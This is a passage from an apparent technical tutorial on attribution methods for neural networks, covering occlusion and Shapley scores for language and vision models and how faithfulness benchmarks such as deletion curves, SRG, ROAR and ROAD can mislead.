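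In the meeting prompt, suppose the only plausible days are Friday, with weight 0.3, and Monday, with weight 0.7. The answer "On Friday" has a probability of 0.72 if the prompt contains "Friday" and 0.02 if it contains "Monday". The weighted average is 0.3 × 0.72 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.23, so the score for "Friday" is ln(0.72/0.23) = 1.14. A negative score would mean the alternatives make the answer more probable on average than the actual word does.

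This is the conditional average again, and it has the same weakness as resampling with BERT. The sum always contains the actual token, so Aᵢ cannot exceed −ln B(actual token). A word that the model can easily restore, such as "hot" in "hot air balloons", therefore scores near zero, even if the answer depends strongly on it.

The method also requires a lot of computation. The Llama 3 vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a prompt of 20 tokens requires more than 2.5 million variants. Shilpika and colleagues suggest that using only the most probable tokens would reduce the computation.

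They compared the method with ReAGent, LIME, leave-one-out and two gradient methods on six models and seven prompts, using four tests of faithfulness. In most cases their method was the best or close to it. But the models were small, with 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and seven prompts are too few to establish a general ranking. At least one of the tests removed tokens by replacing them, which may favour a score that is itself computed by replacing tokens.

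Shilpika and colleagues give an example of how an analyst can use a negative score. They gave Llama-3.2-1B a short text labelled "Passage", followed by a question about when the Cassini space probe was launched. The model gave the right year in a garbled answer. The second half of the word "Passage" had a negative score, and the alternatives suggested that the label "Sentence" would suit the model better. When the researchers changed the label, the answer became coherent.

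### Why fixed reasoning hides the prompt's effect

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose a prompt says "Ann has three boxes. Each box holds four pens. How many pens does she have?" The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then answers "12". If the analyst removes "Ann has three boxes" but leaves the reasoning in place, the answer "12" is still almost certain. The removed sentence therefore gets a score near zero, even though the model needed it to write the reasoning.

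The analyst could score the reasoning and the answer as one text. The sentence about the boxes would then get credit for making "3 × 4" probable. But this counts every part of the reasoning equally, including remarks that did not influence the answer.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace the credit back through the reasoning instead:

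1. For each sentence the model wrote, score every earlier sentence, in both the prompt and the reasoning. Any attribution method can supply these scores.
2. Set negative scores to zero and divide the rest by their total, so that the scores for each written sentence add up to 1.
3. Pass the credit that a reasoning sentence receives back to the sentences that influenced it, until all of it reaches the prompt.

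If A is the matrix of scores from step 2, the total influence is A + A² + A³ + …, where Aⁿ covers paths with n steps. This sum equals A(I − A)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix.

In the pen example, suppose 0.9 of the credit for the answer goes to the reasoning, 0.05 to the sentence about pens and 0.05 to the one about blue. Half of the reasoning's credit goes to the boxes and half to the pens. Tracing the credit through the graph gives the boxes 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, the pens 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.50, and blue 0.05. Without the graph, the boxes would get nothing, and the pens and blue would look equally important.

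Walker and Ewetz tested this on mathematics problems with meaningless sentences inserted between the real ones. They counted a relevant sentence as found if its share of the credit was between half and one and a half times an equal share. The table gives the average proportion found:

| Source of the scores | Llama 3 8B, direct | Llama 3 8B, graph | Qwen 3 8B, direct | Qwen 3 8B, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
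| Masking one sentence at a time | 0.262 | 0.437 | 0.230 | 0.425 |
| ReAGent | 0.309 | 0.472 | 0.250 | 0.436 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.160 | 0.151 | 0.582 | 0.580 |

The graph helped masking and ReAGent a lot but made almost no difference to Integrated Gradients on these two models. The measure gives better scores to explanations that spread credit evenly, and passing credit back through the reasoning tends to spread it that way. Walker and Ewetz also removed prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the probability of the output fell. The graph improved this result for every method, model and dataset, although often only slightly.

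In the second step of the method, setting negative scores to zero hides any sentence that counted against the answer. Dividing by the total also means that a reasoning sentence passes on all its credit, even if the sentence came mostly from the model's own knowledge and hardly depended on the prompt.

### Writing the reasoning again

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) measures how a sentence in a model's reasoning affects the final answer, while letting the later reasoning change. The researchers stop the model before the sentence and let it continue many times. They keep the continuations whose first sentence differs in meaning from the original, and compare their final answers with those from continuations that start after the original sentence. If 90% of answers are correct with the sentence and 50% without it, the sentence has a large effect. They found that sentences in which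 the model makes a plan or reconsiders its approach tend to have more influence than sentences that carry out calculations.

Sampling continuations can take far more computation than scoring a fixed text. With 100 continuations for each of 50 sentences, the model generates 5,000 partial solutions. The result is also imprecise. When the proportions being compared are near 50%, the difference between two sets of 100 answers has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

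An analyst can test a prompt sentence in the same way by removing it, having the model reason from the start several times, and counting how often it gives each answer. This method captures any effect the sentence has through the model's reasoning, and it requires only text. A low score may still mean that the model reached the same answer another way.

### When a prompt repeats itself

Prompts often repeat information, because a search tool returns overlapping pages or a conversation restates an instruction. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) argue in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* that repetition should not make information look more important. They score each part of the prompt by its *conditional mutual information* with the output, which is how much knowing that part reduces uncertainty about the output when the rest of the prompt is already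 known. They then divide each score by the total for all parts.

Sengupta and colleagues illustrate the aim with someone who asks three people the way to a café. The first says to turn left, the second repeats this, the third says to turn right, and the person turns left. They argue that a good explanation should mainly credit the first speaker and give the second almost nothing. But their formula gives both speakers zero if their advice is identical, because either one makes the other unnecessary. They prove this and present it as an advantage. This is the "1 OR 1" problem, and it means that the advice that caused the left turn gets no credit.

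The experiments by Sengupta and colleagues show little advantage for the new score over simpler methods. On 30 GPT-2 prompts with overlapping passages, the new score and leave-one-out had identical results on both measures. On 20 reading-comprehension prompts, the new score split credit between duplicates less than masking did (0.50 against 0.73), but attention weights split it least (0.29). The new score's rankings were also much less stable than masking's when the researchers repeated or reworded content (a correlation of 0.31 against 0.81). Sengupta and colleagues attribute this to moving credit away from duplicates.

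Masking the question in a prompt can disrupt a language model's answer regardless of the evidence. In one example, masking gave 92% of the credit to the question. The analyst can avoid this by always keeping the question and scoring only the supporting text. When passages are repeated, it makes sense to remove all the copies together, then restore one and check whether the original answer returns.

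### Questions about videos

Masking can show whether a vision-language model uses an image or video when answering questions about it. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (Pollard and Wray, 2025) estimated Shapley values for six video models on multiple-choice questions. The study treated each frame and each word as a unit, replacing masked frames with black frames and masked words with blank space. It used 5,000 masks per question and scored the model's output for the letter of the correct option.

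The text generally outweighed the video, but most of its influence came from the answer options. On EgoSchema, a set of questions about first-person videos, the options accounted for 56% to 75% of the total absolute Shapley value in the four stronger models. The question accounted for only 13% to 18%, and the video for 11% to 30%. Accuracy with each part hidden points the same way:

| Model | Nothing hidden | Video hidden | Question hidden | Options hidden |
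|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video | 72% | 46% | 76% | 14% |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 70% | 44% | 64% | 22% |
| LongVA | 48% | 38% | 42% | 18% |

Random guessing would score 20%. The models can often choose the right option without seeing the question, probably because the options are full sentences that describe what might happen in the video. The test used only 50 questions, so the rise from 72% to 76% is a difference of two answers. When Pollard and Wray added wrong options taken from other questions, the video and the question had more influence.

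The shares for video should be interpreted with caution. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the Shapley value divides the credit for one event among many of them, and each frame looks unimportant. Adding up absolute values has the opposite effect, because random errors in the estimates accumulate instead of cancelling. VideoLLaMA3 had the largest video share on EgoSchema and also used the most frames (180), so some of that share may be noise.

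### Answers that ignore the image

A model may say that the bananas in a picture are yellow because bananas usually are. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, measure this by comparing the model's output with the one it gives to the text alone. Their value function is

v(S) = D(text only, nothing kept) − D(text only, S)

where D is the KL divergence between two sets of answer probabilities. A positive Shapley value means that a word or image region pulls the model towards its text-only answer, and a negative one means that it pulls the model away. If a is the average value for the words and b the average for the image regions, the overall score is

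bias = a − [ln(1 + e⁻ᵇ) − ln 2]

The bracket is zero when the image has no effect, and it grows when the image pulls the model away from the text-only answer.

They tested nine models on pictures that contradict common sense. The models answered correctly in 96% of the tenth of cases with the lowest bias scores, compared with 15% of the tenth with the highest. A randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher bias score than a randomly chosen right one 83.5% of the time. On two sets of ordinary photographs, the figure for Qwen3-VL-8B was only 63% to 64%.

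The strong result partly follows from the choice of pictures. The common-sense answer is wrong and there are only two answers to choose from, so a model that keeps to its text-only answer is usually wrong. Comparing the score with a simpler check, such as how far the answer changes when the image is removed, would show how much the Shapley values add. There is some evidence that the score is useful, however. Training eight models to lower the score raised their accuracy on the unusual pictures by an average of 4.5 percentage points compared with the same training without the score, and seven of the eight improved.

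Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues also trained an explainer network to predict the Shapley values. The explainer takes 0.13 seconds per question, compared with 23.4 seconds for KernelSHAP with 1,500 masks, and their overall bias scores had a correlation of about 0.99. KernelSHAP with 200 masks did slightly better, but took 3.3 seconds. The correlation does not measure how accurate the values for single words or image regions are. The explainer also receives the distance between the full answer and the text-only answer as an input, which probably makes the overall score easier to predict.

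### Tracing image evidence through reasoning

Reasoning also hides the effect of images. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a police officer's cap supports the answer through reasoning words such as "wearing" and "badge". When they scored only direct influence, the cap ranked 164th of 176 image patches. Following the single strongest path through the reasoning raised it to 51st, and adding up all the paths raised it to second.

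Their method, VTRACE, adds up paths much as Walker and Ewetz do. It calculates the influence between each pair of tokens from the model's attention and internal values, so it needs full access to the model but not a separate run for every mask. It took 0.26 seconds to explain a complete response.

Scores for image patches and words need a common scale, because they tend to rank words too high. VTRACE sets this scale by masking. It measures how much the log-probability of the response falls when the image, the text prompt, or both are hidden, then calculates a Shapley value for the image and one for the text. If the falls are 2, 5 and 6, the image gets (2 + 6 − 5)/2 = 1.5 and the text gets (5 + 6 − 2)/2 = 4.5. VTRACE then rescales the patch scores to make up a quarter (1.5/6) of the total, without changing the order of the patches.

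VTRACE did better than seven other methods on six sets of visual reasoning questions. The next table shows how much each step contributed for Qwen3-VL-8B, using the average probability of the response as tokens are restored or removed in ranked order:

| Version | Restoring tokens (higher is better) | Removing tokens (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.610 | 0.187 |
| Without the common scale | 0.602 | 0.200 |
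| Without paths through the reasoning | 0.470 | 0.273 |

Most of the gain came from the paths. However, the tests hold the written response fixed and measure only how probable it remains, so they do not show whether the model would have answered differently if it had reasoned again without the highlighted patches. For a single important case, an analyst can check this by hiding those patches and letting the model write a new response.

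## Testing whether the scores match the model's behaviour

*Faithfulness* is how well an explanation's scores match the model's behaviour. Researchers usually test it by hiding units in order of their scores and recording how the output changes.

### Deletion and insertion on five units

An imaginary classifier gives a photograph a 0.90 probability of "dog". The units are the dog's face, body and tail, the grass and the sky. Grass and sky have no effect, so the probability depends only on the visible parts of the dog:

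| Visible parts | Probability |
|---|---|
| Face, body, tail | 0.90 |
| Face, body | 0.85 |
| Face, tail | 0.80 |
| Body, tail | 0.50 |
| Face | 0.70 |
| Body | 0.30 |
| Tail | 0.20 |
| None | 0.10 |

Ranking A is face, body, tail, grass, sky. Ranking B is body, grass, face, tail, sky. A *deletion curve* shows the output as the units disappear, with the highest-ranked first:

| Units removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
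|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Ranking B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.48 |

The average is the deletion score. Lower is better, so A has the better score. The top-k test of Jain and colleagues uses a single point on such a curve.

An *insertion curve* starts with everything hidden and restores the highest-ranked units first. Higher is better here, and A again has the better score, 0.73 to 0.56. With the same replacement, removing the lowest-ranked units first produces the same images in reverse order, so the average output equals the insertion score. In practice, deletion and insertion tests often use different replacements, and Møller and colleagues follow the common convention of black pixels for deletion and blurred ones for insertion.

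Researchers who work with text often use two simpler measures. *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in output when the top units are removed, and *sufficiency* is the fall when only the top units remain. With the top two units, A has a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70 and a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. B's values are 0.10 and 0.60. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good, although some papers reverse the sign of sufficiency.

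These four measures use only the ranking. *Infidelity* also tests the size of the scores:

infidelity = average of [sum of the removed units' scores − actual fall in output]²

The average covers many random masks. The leave-one-out scores for the photograph are 0.40 for the face, 0.10 for the body and 0.05 for the tail. The face and body scores add up to a predicted fall of 0.50 when both are hidden together, but the actual fall is 0.70, so this mask contributes the square of the difference, 0.04. Doubling every score would raise the mask's contribution to 0.09 without changing any of the other measures.

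### Why the test can favour a method

These tests mask the input, as occlusion explanations do. Suppose a classifier responds to a grey patch on the grass as it would to pavement, which makes "dog" less likely. Leave-one-out with grey patches gives the grass a high score, and a deletion test with grey patches appears to confirm it. Because the explanation and the test share the same distortion, their agreement is weak evidence of how the model uses the grass in the original photograph.

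Even for a linear model, which attribution method scores best can depend on how the test replaces inputs. Suppose f = 2x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5. Setting x₁ to zero changes the output by 2 and setting x₂ to zero changes it by 5, so x₂ should rank first. But if the test adds the same amount of noise to either input, x₁ changes the output twice as much, so x₁ should rank first. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Back to the Baseline* that, for linear models, occlusion, RISE and Integrated Gradients are optimal when the test replaces inputs with zeros, while plain gradients are optimal when it adds uniform noise.

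One precaution is to test with a replacement that none of the methods uses. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) describes tests that fill removed pixels with the average colour of the training images, to avoid matching the black reference of Integrated Gradients. This removes the advantage that Integrated Gradients would get from a match, but average-coloured patches can still disrupt a model's predictions. A different kind of test is more suitable for methods trained directly on insertion or deletion scores.

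### Forty versions of the same test

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how much these choices matter. They ran the test in 40 versions, combining four numbers of superpixels (25 to 5,000), two ResNet-50s with different training, and five replacements:

- the dataset's average colour
- content from a random training image
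- a colour from the same image
- a simple algorithm that fills gaps from the surrounding pixels
- a diffusion model that paints in new content

In each version, they compared random scores with several methods that use the network's internals, on 100 ImageNet photographs. The 40 versions produced 17 different rankings of the methods when the most important units went first, and 23 when the least important went first. The next table shows how three of the methods ranked. *Saliency* is the size of the gradient, and *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) passes the output back through the network one layer at a time.

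| Place | Training image, most important first | Training image, least important first | Diffusion, most important first | Diffusion, least important first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated Gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated Gradients |
| 2 | LRP | Saliency | Saliency | LRP |
| 3 | Saliency | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Saliency |

Integrated Gradients comes first in two columns and last in the other two. Blücher and colleagues point out that someone promoting a particular method could pick the version that suits it best.

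To explain the disagreement, they measured how well the model handles each kind of masked image. They removed units in random order and averaged the probability of the original class over the removal steps. This average, which they call the Reference-Out-of-Model-Scope (R-OMS) score, is high if the model still assigns a high probability to the original class when images are heavily masked. For the imaginary dog photograph, it is 0.53.

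The choice of replacement affected R-OMS most, with a typical spread of 0.188 between the options. The number of superpixels came next (0.074), followed by the model (0.055) and the shape of the superpixels (0.037). Filling the hidden areas with a diffusion model gave the highest values, and filling them with content from other photographs gave low ones. One of the two ResNet-50s had been trained on images that included heavily altered ones, and it stayed confident when plain patches covered parts of the image, while the other did not. So looking at the masked image isn't enough to tell whether a replacement is harmless.

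R-OMS is also the score of a random ranking, which limits how far any ranking can beat random in each test. A deletion score can't fall below 0, so removing the most important units first can beat random by at most R-OMS. Removing the least important first can beat it by at most 1 − R-OMS. If R-OMS is 0.1, a perfect ranking can beat random by at most 0.1 in the first test and 0.9 in the second. Consistent with this, as R-OMS rose in the experiments, the gap between methods grew in the first test (a correlation of 0.88) and shrank in the second (−0.92). When R-OMS was very low, random scores beat established methods in both tests.

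Their solution is to combine the two tests into the *symmetric relevance gain* (SRG):

SRG = average output with the least important units removed first − average output with the most important removed first

A random ranking scores zero on average, whatever the replacement. In the dog example, A scores 0.73 − 0.32 = 0.41 and B scores 0.56 − 0.48 = 0.08. With SRG, the 40 versions gave only seven rankings, which differed mainly in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score across the versions was 0.0005, compared with 0.011 and 0.013 for the separate tests.

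### What the combined measure leaves open

Blücher and colleagues then used SRG to compare occlusion methods with the others, on 25 superpixels and with gaps filled from the surrounding pixels:

| Method | SRG |
|---|---|
| Shapley values, same replacement as the test | 0.47 |
| Shapley values, average colour | 0.40 |
| LRP | 0.35 |
| Leave-one-out, same replacement as the test | 0.33 |
| Saliency | 0.25 |
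| Integrated Gradients | 0.23 |

Using the same replacement in the explanation and the test improved the score by 0.07 here. Across four replacements, a mismatch worsened it by up to 0.072, and matching was never more than 0.002 worse than the best alternative. Since Shapley values stayed ahead even with a mismatch, Blücher and colleagues conclude that the choice of replacement doesn't dominate the test. However, the Shapley values also used the same 25 superpixels as the test and, like the test, measure what happens when superpixels are removed, which Integrated Gradients does not.

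A high R-OMS is also ambiguous. It may mean that the model handles masked images well, or that the replacement has restored the missing evidence. For example, if a dog's face is masked but its body is visible, a diffusion model may well generate a new face.

Picard and colleagues found this trade-off in all the replacements they tested. Replacements that removed more information also produced images less like the network's training data. Even with more than 15 attribution methods and a wider choice of replacements, SRG rankings still depended partly on the replacement. Insertion rankings were more stable than deletion rankings, but 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike the training data. The insertion test therefore mainly rewards methods that quickly make the image recognisable again. For most replacements, the network confidently predicted some class even when the replacement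 filled the whole picture.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) examines how sensitive such tests are to the replacement by running them on a transformer for breast MRI scans with black, white, the darkest value in each scan, and attention masking. SRG is still useful for comparing methods under one fixed set-up, and Pihlgren and Främling used it in their large comparison of occlusion methods. But rankings can agree and still be wrong, so getting fewer different rankings doesn't by itself show that SRG measures faithfulness better.

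### Remove and retrain

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) trained a new network on the altered images so that they would not be unfamiliar to it. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, the ImageNet accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network trained from scratch on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the fall therefore came from the images being unfamiliar to the original network rather than from lost information.

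Their test, *remove and retrain* (ROAR), has three steps:

1. Score the pixels of every training and test image with the method under test.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour.
3. Train a new network on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall in accuracy counts in the method's favour.

ROAR was first tested on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. With the worst possible ranking, which puts the useless features first, an ordinary deletion test still showed a rapid fall in accuracy. ROAR correctly showed no fall until all 12 useless features had been removed. On three photograph collections, three gradient methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation) did no better than random scores. Only two ways of combining many noisy gradient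 maps clearly beat random scores.

ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network, which is a different model from the one being explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this objection, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original model as well. This doesn't follow if the original did not use some of the available evidence. Suppose a bird classifier uses only the water behind each duck. An explanation that wrongly highlights the ducks would do well on ROAR, because deleting them removes information that the retrained network could have used.

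ROAR can also give a poor result for a correct explanation. The newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting", but if the analyst deletes that word everywhere and retrains, the new classifier can use religious vocabulary and stay accurate. ROAR therefore tests whether the highlighted units contain information about the class that the rest of the input doesn't, which is largely a property of the dataset.

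### When the mask gives away the answer

Retraining also lets a network learn from the shape of the mask. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network on the masks alone. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, it reached almost 80% accuracy with the masks from one method, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. ROAR would give that method a worse score because its masks reveal the class, even if they mark the important pixels well.

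Their alternative, *remove and debias* (ROAD), makes the mask hard to see. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weight 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Where neighbours are missing too, it solves for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise.

Rong and colleagues compared the rankings of eight attribution methods under different versions of the test:

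| Correlation between rankings | Fixed colour | ROAD's filling |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most and least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Since retraining hardly changed the rankings any more, ROAD leaves it out, and one evaluation took 33 seconds instead of about 3,900. ROAD measures how the original network responds when the chosen pixels are smoothed over with the colours of neighbouring pixels, so the objection about testing a different model no longer applies. Scattered pixels are easy to reconstruct from their neighbours, so removing them takes away little information.

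ROAR and ROAD give blurry heatmaps an advantage. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred finished heatmaps without using the image or the network, so the blurring couldn't add information about the model. It still improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. On bird photographs, accuracy was 71% after ROAR removed half of each image as randomly scattered pixels, and 28% after it removed half as one random rectangle. An analyst should therefore compare a heatmap with random regions of similar size and shape, because beating random single pixels may only show that the heatmap is smooth.

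Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, keep the retraining but use the same network to test every method. They remove one random patch from half of the images and fine-tune the network on the full set. Because the patch is random, the mask is unrelated to the class. They then remove each patch in turn and correlate the drop in output with the patch's total attribution. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 took about seven hours and raised its accuracy on complete images from 76.1% to 76.9%.

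The fine-tuned network still differs from the original, although much less than one trained from scratch. A bigger limitation is that the test removes only one patch at a time. Leave-one-out on the same patches would get a perfect score by definition, even when it assigns zero to two patches that both carry the same evidence.

### Keeping the same amount of text

Zhixue Zhao and Boxuan Shan, who developed ReAGent, proposed "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency for language models, which remove tokens at random with probabilities based on their scores. For sufficiency, a token with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying, and otherwise the test sets its embedding to zero. For comprehensiveness, the same token has an 80% chance of being removed.

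Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a method with generally high scores keeps more of the text. With Llama on film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, compared with 18 for Integrated Gradients. Random scores then got the better soft sufficiency result, 0.132 against 0.089.

Their solution, published in January 2026, raises all of a method's scores to the same power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π. If two tokens score 0.64 and 0.16, the average is 0.40. For a target of 0.60, α is 1/2, and the scores become 0.80 and 0.40. The tokens' order stays the same, but every method keeps the same expected share of the text.

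The test then compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after masking. It uses the Hellinger distance H, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common:

- Sufficiency = (H₀ − H_keep) / H₀, or 0 if this is negative
- Comprehensiveness = H_remove / H₀

H₀ is the distance after setting every embedding to zero. H_keep is the distance when high-scoring tokens are more likely to be kept, and H_remove is the distance when they are more likely to be removed. Higher is better for both metrics. Huang and Chan repeat this for 19 values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, with 15 random masks each, and calculate the area under the curve.

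The Grad-ELLM paper tests eight attribution methods and random scores on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using three classification datasets and two that require written answers. No method was consistently best on sufficiency. The paper's own method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models. On one model, it scored 0.919, against 0.887 for the next best method and 0.779 for random scores. But that lead came entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Without BoolQ, Grad-ELLM's average is 0.550, below the 0.568 scored by a method that blanks out one token's internal values at a time.

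On the other model, Grad-ELLM scored highest at 0.520, but the next best method scored 0.517 and random scores reached 0.499. For short film reviews on that model, random scores had the highest comprehensiveness. Huang and Chan report that the methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5, and say it is unclear whether the model needs more context or the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

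Controlling the amount of text makes the comparison fairer, but the masked text is still unnatural. The test sets embeddings to zero, which disturbed classifiers more than the mask token did in experiments by Hase and colleagues. It also requires scores between 0 and 1, so an analyst must rescale the scores from any method that gives negative ones. The comparison didn't include LIME or KernelSHAP, so the results don't show how well they would do.

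### Random networks and the dead salmon

One control that needs no masking benchmark is to replace the network's weights with random numbers and recompute the explanation. If the heatmap hardly changes, it depends little on what the network learned and may just follow the edges in the image. For this reason, Hooker and colleagues also included an edge detector in their comparison.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a broader argument for this control. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. The paper argues that methods for interpreting neural networks can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing.

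The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis on B random networks as well as the trained one. If the result is at least as strong in b of them, then

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. The experiments concern *probes*, small classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal values. At every layer of BERT, probes for sentiment did much better than guessing, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those for 100 random versions of BERT.

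For attributions, the paper suggests measuring the correlation between the scores and the actual effects of changing the input. This doesn't suit occlusion methods, because leave-one-out scores perfectly match the effects of removing single units in both random and trained networks, so p would be 1 even though the scores are accurate. A better test uses a result that a random network should not produce, such as a high score for a cue the trained network is known to use.

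Passing this control is only weak evidence that the scores match the model's behaviour. Occlusion scores are computed from the model's outputs, so they will usually change when the weights do, even if the mask distorts every score.

### Images with known parts

Synthetic images let researchers remove part of an object without painting over it. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduces 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images. To remove a beak, the software draws the same scene again without it. The training images also include birds with missing parts, so the network has been trained on pictures like these. When several species fit the remaining parts, all of them count as correct.

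This allows two kinds of test. In the first, the analyst removes each part, records the fall in output, and checks whether the explanation's scores rank the parts in the same order. The second uses sets of parts that, by design, are enough to identify a species, such as a beak and tail that only one species has together. A network that classifies these birds correctly must use at least one such set, and the explanation should highlight one too. Hesse and colleagues also remove background objects to check whether the network ignores them.

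The first test again favours leave-one-out, because it removes one part at a time. The second test shows which parts could identify the bird, but when several sets are sufficient, it doesn't show which set the network used. A method that works on cartoon birds with five parts may also fail on a cluttered photograph. Planted rules, such as the code words in Delaunay's emergency notes, are a similar check for text.

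### The order of the checks

ROAR tests a method over a whole dataset, so an analyst who wants to check one explanation doesn't need it. It makes sense to start with the checks that take little compute, because a failure there can make the later results meaningless.

1. Repeat the calculation with new random masks. If the top units change, the explanation needs more masks.
2. Compute them on a few copies of the model with random weights. If the heatmaps look much the same, they reflect the image, the choice of units or the masking procedure.
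3. Remove units in random order and plot the output. A collapse after a few units suggests that the replacement disrupts the model. If the output barely falls even when most of the input is gone, the replacement may be restoring the evidence.
4. Remove units in ranked order, once from the top and once from the bottom, and compare both curves with random rankings of the same units.
   - If neither beats random, the ranking is wrong or the mask still dominates the output.
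   - If only removal from the top fails, the top units may be enough for the prediction but replaceable, because lower-ranked units carry the same evidence.
   - If only removal from the bottom fails, the model probably needs some low-ranked units as well.
5. Repeat the fourth check with a replacement that the explanation did not use. If the advantage over random disappears, the scores may describe the model's reaction to the first replacement.
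6. For an important decision, try the method on a model with a known cue of the kind the analyst is looking for. If the method misses the cue, its failure to find one in the real model is not evidence that none exists.

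## Deciding what may be concluded from the scores

Scores can match a model's behaviour and still mislead the people who read them. Take an imaginary classifier that estimates the probability of pneumonia from chest X-rays. In one scan, the highest score falls on a small printed label with the hospital's name. People might draw any of four conclusions from this heatmap:

| Claim | For the X-ray | Evidence it needs |
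|---|---|---|
| The output changes under this mask | Covering the label with grey lowers the probability | One run with the label covered |
| The output would change under a realistic edit | The same scan without a label would get a lower probability | A run on a scan with the label cleanly removed |
| The model uses this concept | The classifier uses the hospital's name | Labels added to and removed from many scans, with other text for comparison |
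| This part of the world caused the outcome | Treatment at this hospital causes pneumonia | A study of patients that separates causes from correlations |

A leave-one-out score directly measures how masking one part of the input changes the output. A Shapley value averages over many masks, so the analyst should still cover the label alone before claiming that doing so changes the output.

To make a realistic edit, the analyst has to choose what replaces the hospital label. Filling the corner with the scan's dark background tests the effect of having no label, while pasting in another hospital's label tests the effect of the name. These effects can differ from each other and from the effect of a grey square.

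Even a clean edit of one scan doesn't show that the classifier uses the hospital's name, because it may react to any bright text in a corner. If pasting the label onto scans from other hospitals raises the probability, but pasting random letters of the same size does not, the name is a much better explanation than bright text alone.

No test of the classifier can show what causes pneumonia. The hospital may treat more serious cases, so its name predicts the disease without causing it. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that models with nearly the same accuracy often rely on different features. Another classifier might do equally well without the label.

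Sarpong and Commey list causal statements from applied papers, such as "Feature i caused the prediction", and object that no standard attribution method supports them without strong assumptions. Their objection is right for claims about patients, but it seems too strict for claims about the model itself, since changing an input by hand and rerunning the model is an experiment.

### What complete scores cannot reveal

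An applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would raise their loan score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can be no better than guessing at answering such questions.

Their theorem concerns someone who sees only the scores and must choose between two descriptions of the model, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income". Each description covers changes of up to δ from the actual income. *Specificity* is the lowest probability of a correct choice among all models that fit the first description, and *sensitivity* is the lowest among all models that fit the second. The theorem states that

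specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss already reaches 1, with 1/2 for each. The result holds under these conditions:

- The attribution method satisfies completeness and is *linear*. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP with the independent average meet both conditions.
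- The feature varies continuously, and at least some of its reference values lie outside the small range in question.
- The possible models include ones that follow either description inside that range and consist of straight-line pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough for this, but linear models are not.

A model with one input is enough to show the problem. Let the actual value be 1 and the reference 0, with straight lines between the points in the table. Any complete method must give the input a score of f(1) − f(0):

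| Model | Output at 0 | At 0.8 | At 1 | At 1.2 | Score | Effect of a small increase from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | Output rises |
| B | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | Output falls |
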